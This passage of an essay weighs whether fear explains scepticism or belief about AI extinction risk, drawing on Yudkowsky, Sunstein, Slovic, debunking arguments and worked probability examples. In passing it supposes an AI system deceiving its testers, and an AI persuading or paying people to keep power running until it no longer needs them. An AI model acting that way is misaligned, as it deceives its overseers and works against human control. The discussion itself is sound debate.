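If better research showed that fear usually raises people's credence in AI extinction, sceptics would have refuted the premise about how people tend to respond to fear. They still wouldn't have shown that fear has little to do with disbelief, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a thousand people hear the case that AI could cause human extinction, and it frightens them all. Their fear leads 600 to raise their credence, has no effect on 300, and leads 100 to lower their credence enough to become disbelievers. Of the 300 whose credence didn't change, 150 already disbelieved. For simplicity, assume that all 600 end up taking extinction seriously.

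| Effect of fear on credence | People | Disbelievers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it | 600 | 0 |
| No effect | 300 | 150 |
| Lowers it into disbelief | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 |

Fear raises credence in 600 people and lowers it in 100, yet it explains the disbelief of those 100, who are 40% of the 250 disbelievers. The 600 don't reduce that share because they are no longer in the group whose views we are trying to explain.

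If fear led 600 of 1,000 people to raise their credence in AI extinction by 10 percentage points each, led 100 to lower theirs by 15, and left the rest unchanged, the average would rise by (600 × 10 − 100 × 15) / 1,000, which is 4.5 points. A researcher who looked only at the average would correctly conclude that fear increases belief in AI extinction on average, but would miss the 100 people who disbelieved because they were afraid.

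The example doesn't help proponents much either. It assumes that everyone is frightened, which favours them, yet a proponent who picked a disbeliever at random and blamed fear would be wrong 60% of the time. If we add another 1,000 people who heard the same case calmly, of whom 400 disbelieve, fear explains only 100 of 650 disbelievers, or 15%. If fear had pushed only ten of the original thousand into disbelief, it would explain 10 of that group's 160 disbelievers, or about 6%. Nobody has the numbers needed to work out the real share, and the Harvard survey doesn't supply them, because nobody asked whether the few people who lowered their estimates were frightened.

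### What it would take to diagnose one person

People who say that sceptics are in denial could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fear generally makes people disbelieve in AI extinction | Randomly chosen people have a lower average credence when the same arguments come in a more frightening form |
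| Fear makes some people disbelieve | More people lower their credence in the frightened group than in a calm group |
| Fear makes this person disbelieve | Facts about when the person began to disbelieve, and how they judge similar arguments that don't frighten them |

An experimenter could test the general claim by giving two groups the same arguments, showing one group a distressing film about a family's last days, and then asking everyone for the probability of AI extinction. The film must contain no new evidence about AI, and the experimenter would need to check that it frightened people, since Efendić's pictures of car crashes barely did.

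To test whether fear lowers *some* people's credence, a study must count the people whose credence falls, because the average can rise even when a few people's credence falls. It also needs a calm group, because people asked the same question twice often change their answers for no particular reason. If 100 of 1,000 frightened people lowered their credence but so did 90 of 1,000 calm people, only the extra ten would be evidence of fear's effect.

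Even a perfect experiment of this kind couldn't identify which of the 100 were the ten. To say that fear explains one person's disbelief, a proponent has to know something about that person. It helps to know which came first, because fear that came after the disbelief can't have produced it. It also helps to know whether the person has a double standard. If someone expects AI to cure ageing by 2035 but calls it glorified autocomplete when the subject is extinction, that inconsistency needs explaining, whereas someone who dismisses both forecasts as hype is at least treating them alike.

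A double standard shows only that something other than the evidence is influencing a person's judgement. It could be fear, but it could equally be fondness for the technology or a career that depends on it. Other people's behaviour might also explain why someone is unconcerned. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke came into a room from under a door. Among people who were alone, 75% left to report it, compared with only 10% of those in the room with two actors who deliberately ignored it. People look around to see whether others are alarmed, and since everyone is trying to look composed, they conclude that nothing is wrong. Someone could likewise ignore AI because nobody at work mentions it, without suppressing any terror.

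Sunstein describes how beliefs spread from person to person. One person worries about global warming, a friend adopts the worry because he trusts her, and a third person goes along because two people now agree. Sunstein adds that indifference can spread in the same way. The last person in such a chain may have formed no view of her own, in which case fear would not explain what she believes.

When a sceptic publishes reasons, a proponent has more to respond to. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials. A superintelligent AI would presumably see this and keep humanity alive. It could safely get rid of us only after mines, power stations, shipping and chip factories had become fully automatic, and each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene.

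Richards and colleagues say that AI could be implicated in millions of deaths, for instance through autonomous nuclear weapons, and that climate change may be an existential risk. If their disbelief in AI extinction were denial caused by fear of mass death, one would expect that fear to interfere with these beliefs too. Fear might still have affected their view of the one scenario they reject, but the only evidence for this would be that they reject it. A critic might suspect Agüera y Arcas's motives because he is also a vice president at Google, but his co-authors are university researchers, and the argument about power stations does not depend on who makes it.

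### The charge against believers

Sceptics have their own psychological explanation of the other side's belief. The simplest version is that people who believe in AI extinction dread it so much that they overestimate its probability.

Critics of AI warnings often use the language of fear while making a different accusation. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to a direct charge of fear. It asks whether people drawn to AI doomsday scenarios have traits associated with paranoia, obsessive fear or catastrophic thinking, and whether AI is the latest subject in a long tradition of end-times prophecy. Establishing this would require evidence that believers have more of these traits than sceptics do, and had them before they heard about AI.

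*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* accuses some critics of AI of using fear appeals and exaggerated threats to push policymakers into extreme measures. It concedes that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics argue calmly. This is a complaint about how people persuade others, and an activist who shows a frightening film may be cynical or may believe every word of it for good reasons.

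In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng asks why well-informed people take extreme positions that he thinks owe more to science fiction than to science. He points to incentives, writing that companies training large models have pressed governments to put regulatory burdens on their competitors, and that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their products to interest investors. Such motives might explain what a chief executive tells a senator, but they don't explain Coxon's resignation and have little to do with dread.

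Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) notes that people have expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilization, and civilization is still here, so the demand for technological apocalypses seems to exceed the supply. A long run of false alarms is a fair reason to distrust the next one. But these alarms didn't all fail in the same way. Forecasts of imminent worldwide famine gave dates that passed without one. The claim that a nuclear war would kill everyone remains untested because nobody has fought one on that scale. A correct prediction of extinction could also never appear in such a record, because nobody would survive to add it. The article grants that the reasoning behind each prediction needs to be evaluated separately.

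The research on dread gives the charge against believers no more support than it gives the sceptics' reply, since both require dread to raise credence and the research mostly measured ratings rather than credence. A sceptic who uses nuclear power to show that fear leads people to believe in danger, and then uses the same finding to dismiss Yudkowsky, relies on the same doubtful step twice. The severity effect and people's readiness to believe warnings are more relevant. The severity effect is small, but readiness to believe warnings may have led some believers to accept the case for extinction risk too easily.

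Individual histories matter for people who believe in the risk, just as they do for sceptics. Bengio's dread followed his change of mind, so it can't have caused that change, though it may since have made him slower to reverse it.

Yudkowsky himself makes a better charge against believers, one that doesn't involve fear. People tend to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less probable. At a forecasting congress in 1982, some professional analysts judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Others judged the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities.

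A forecast in which AI spreads biological weapons and then sends drones after the survivors has the same weakness. If a scenario needs five things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has a 33% chance. Believers can answer that extinction doesn't require that particular story. With seven independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Yudkowsky points out that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. He also says his own earlier forecast of a 90% chance of AI between 2005 and 2025, peaking in 2018, now looks to him like "complete gibberish".

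This charge has the advantage that whoever makes it must say which details are doubtful, which brings the argument back to AI. Calling someone frightened doesn't do that. Yudkowsky ends his chapter by warning readers about psychological accusations of every kind. He advises refuting people's factual errors before alleging psychological ones, and says that if there are no factual errors, the psychology hardly matters. His example is a novel about an asteroid destroying civilization. A critic might call it the work of someone who can't cope with modern technology, but to learn how often asteroids hit the Earth, one has to study astronomy. The warning applies equally to his own suggestion that people reject the idea of extinction because it is unpleasant.

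### Whether dread is a mistake

The charge against believers depends on the assumption that dread distorts judgement. Slovic thought that laypeople's dread often reflected reasonable concerns, and he and Sunstein argued about this for years.

Sunstein introduces the dispute with a late-1980s project in which the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries with those of its own experts. The public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, neither of which the experts ranked. The public put indoor radon near the bottom of its list, while the experts considered it a high risk.

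According to Slovic, experts judge risk by counting deaths, whereas laypeople also care about many of the qualities on his scales, such as unfairness and the threat to future generations. He thought laypeople were right to care about these. He called their approach a "rival rationality" and wanted experts and the public to respect each other's views.

Sunstein accepts some of this. He says that experts who look only at the number of lives at stake are "genuinely obtuse", and that it is reasonable to pay special attention to dangers that cause unusual suffering or mainly threaten children. But he doubts that such concerns explain most of the disagreement. The researchers supplied the scales, so Slovic's respondents didn't volunteer these concerns. The ratings also ranked smoking ninth out of 90 hazards and marijuana 85th, which is hard to explain by one being less voluntary or less fair than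 the other. The simplest explanation is that people thought smoking killed far more people.

He suspects that laypeople also overlook benefits. In an example he takes from Howard Margolis, parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, though experts thought the risk was small. When the work closed the schools for weeks and kept the children at home, the parents turned against it. The risk from asbestos had not changed, but they had noticed the inconvenience of removing it.

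Sunstein proposed testing whether people who disagree with experts about a risk also misjudge how many deaths it causes. The answer for nuclear power was mixed. The League members and students who rated it riskiest thought it usually caused few deaths, but they may have overestimated how many people a disaster would kill.

The argument continued after Sunstein published a book, also called *Laws of Fear*, in 2005. The legal scholar Dan Kahan recalls in a post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2016) that Sunstein blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking and wanted to move decisions to expert agencies insulated from politics. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) objected in a long review, *Fear of Democracy*, that people's fears reflect their ideas of a good society. They argued that expert cost-benefit analysis conceals these contested ideas and so detaches the law from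 them.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that culture influences fear through the same mental limitations he had described, partly through social influence, so it isn't an alternative explanation. By "misfearing" he means both fearing things that pose little danger and neglecting serious risks. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that no one committed to democracy can simply dismiss popular views of risk as products of limited reasoning.

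For AI, much of this dispute disappears once we separate how likely extinction is from how much to care about it. A voter might accept that two policies would save the same number of lives on average and still prefer the one that reduces the chance of extinction, because extinction would also end every future generation. Slovic can defend that preference, and no statistic refutes it. But his defence wouldn't justify thinking extinction more likely because it is worse. If dread has raised a believer's credence from 5% to 15% without new evidence, that is a mistake on either man's view.

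Neither view of the dread ratings supports the sceptics' reply to the fear explanation. If Sunstein is right, people dread some hazards because they already think them likely to kill. If Slovic is right, a high rating partly expresses values unrelated to likelihood. The experiments on the affect heuristic don't support the reply either, because they also measured how risky things seemed.

### When a debunking argument should change someone's mind

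Both charges rely on the premise that a belief deserves less trust when fear caused it. But every belief has causes. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps cause his belief and is also his ground for it, since far more boys than girls are called Owen, so learning about this cause gives him no reason for doubt.

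Fear of extinction is different because the horror of an outcome is not evidence about whether it will happen. A sceptic who disbelieves only because extinction is unbearable to contemplate has no grounds for that view, and neither does a believer who relies only on a feeling of doom.

Sometimes, though, fear responds to evidence. An engineer might become frightened after watching an AI system deceive the people testing it. Her fear then depends on something she saw and could describe to others. To debunk her belief, a sceptic would have to show that she would have been just as convinced if the system had behaved perfectly. Similarly, to debunk a sceptic's disbelief, someone would have to show that he would still have disbelieved if the arguments for extinction had been much better.

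A calculation shows how much a successful charge should affect a listener's view. Suppose Maria, who puts the chance of extinction at 20%, learns that a well-informed friend is a sceptic. She thinks 80% of well-informed people would be sceptics if extinction is not coming, and 40% would be if it is. His scepticism is then twice as likely if extinction is not coming, so she should halve her odds of extinction from 1:4 to 1:8, which lowers her credence to 11%.

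Now she learns that he was so frightened of extinction that he would have been a sceptic whatever the evidence. His opinion is therefore no evidence either way, and she should go back to 20%. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that fear fixed his opinion, the probability that he would be a sceptic is 90% if extinction is not coming and 70% if it is, so her credence should be about 16%. Even a fully convincing diagnosis can't raise her credence above the 20% she started with, so a proponent who hopes to raise it further needs arguments about AI.

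The same reasoning applies to the charge against believers. If dread would have made someone believe in AI extinction regardless of the evidence, a listener should ignore that person's opinion. Doing so lowers the listener's credence to what it was before they heard the opinion, but doesn't give them a reason to think extinction unlikely.

A sceptic who discovers that fear has influenced his own judgement shouldn't just adopt the opposite view, since fear may have pushed him towards the right answer. He could reread the evidence, concentrating on whatever he had skipped, and perhaps ask someone who doesn't share his fear to judge his favourite objection. He will have better reasons for his disbelief if he still finds the case for expecting extinction weak. But if he realises that he had barely read that case, he ought to be much less confident until he has read it properly.

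Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, considers whether someone can rationally keep a belief by attributing bias to those who disagree. Both sides of the AI dispute have a theory of the other's psychology, so having one isn't enough. A believer in the risk would need some reason to think that fear has distorted the sceptic's judgement more than dread, loyalty to friends or years of public warnings have distorted his own. A sceptic would need a similar reason.

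Even a justified diagnosis would not change how strong the arguments about AI are. The claim by Richards and colleagues that AI depends on people could be wrong because robots will soon run the factories, or because an AI could persuade or pay people to keep the power on until it no longer needed them. Engineers and economists can investigate those possibilities without knowing whether anyone is afraid. Likewise, a believer's dread has no bearing on whether developers will find a way to control systems more capable than themselves.

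The causes of experts' beliefs matter more to people who can't judge the arguments. The retired nurse isn't going to assess the prospects for automated chip factories, so she has to decide whom to trust, and it would help her to know whose opinions would have been the same whatever the evidence. She can't easily detect fear in a stranger, but she can find out who pays an AI expert. The evidence linking employment to opinion is also more direct. Slovic found that toxicologists who worked for industry were far more optimistic about chemical risks than those in government or universities. She should discount the opinions of a laboratory's chief scientist and those of a campaigner whose salary depends on the alarm equally.
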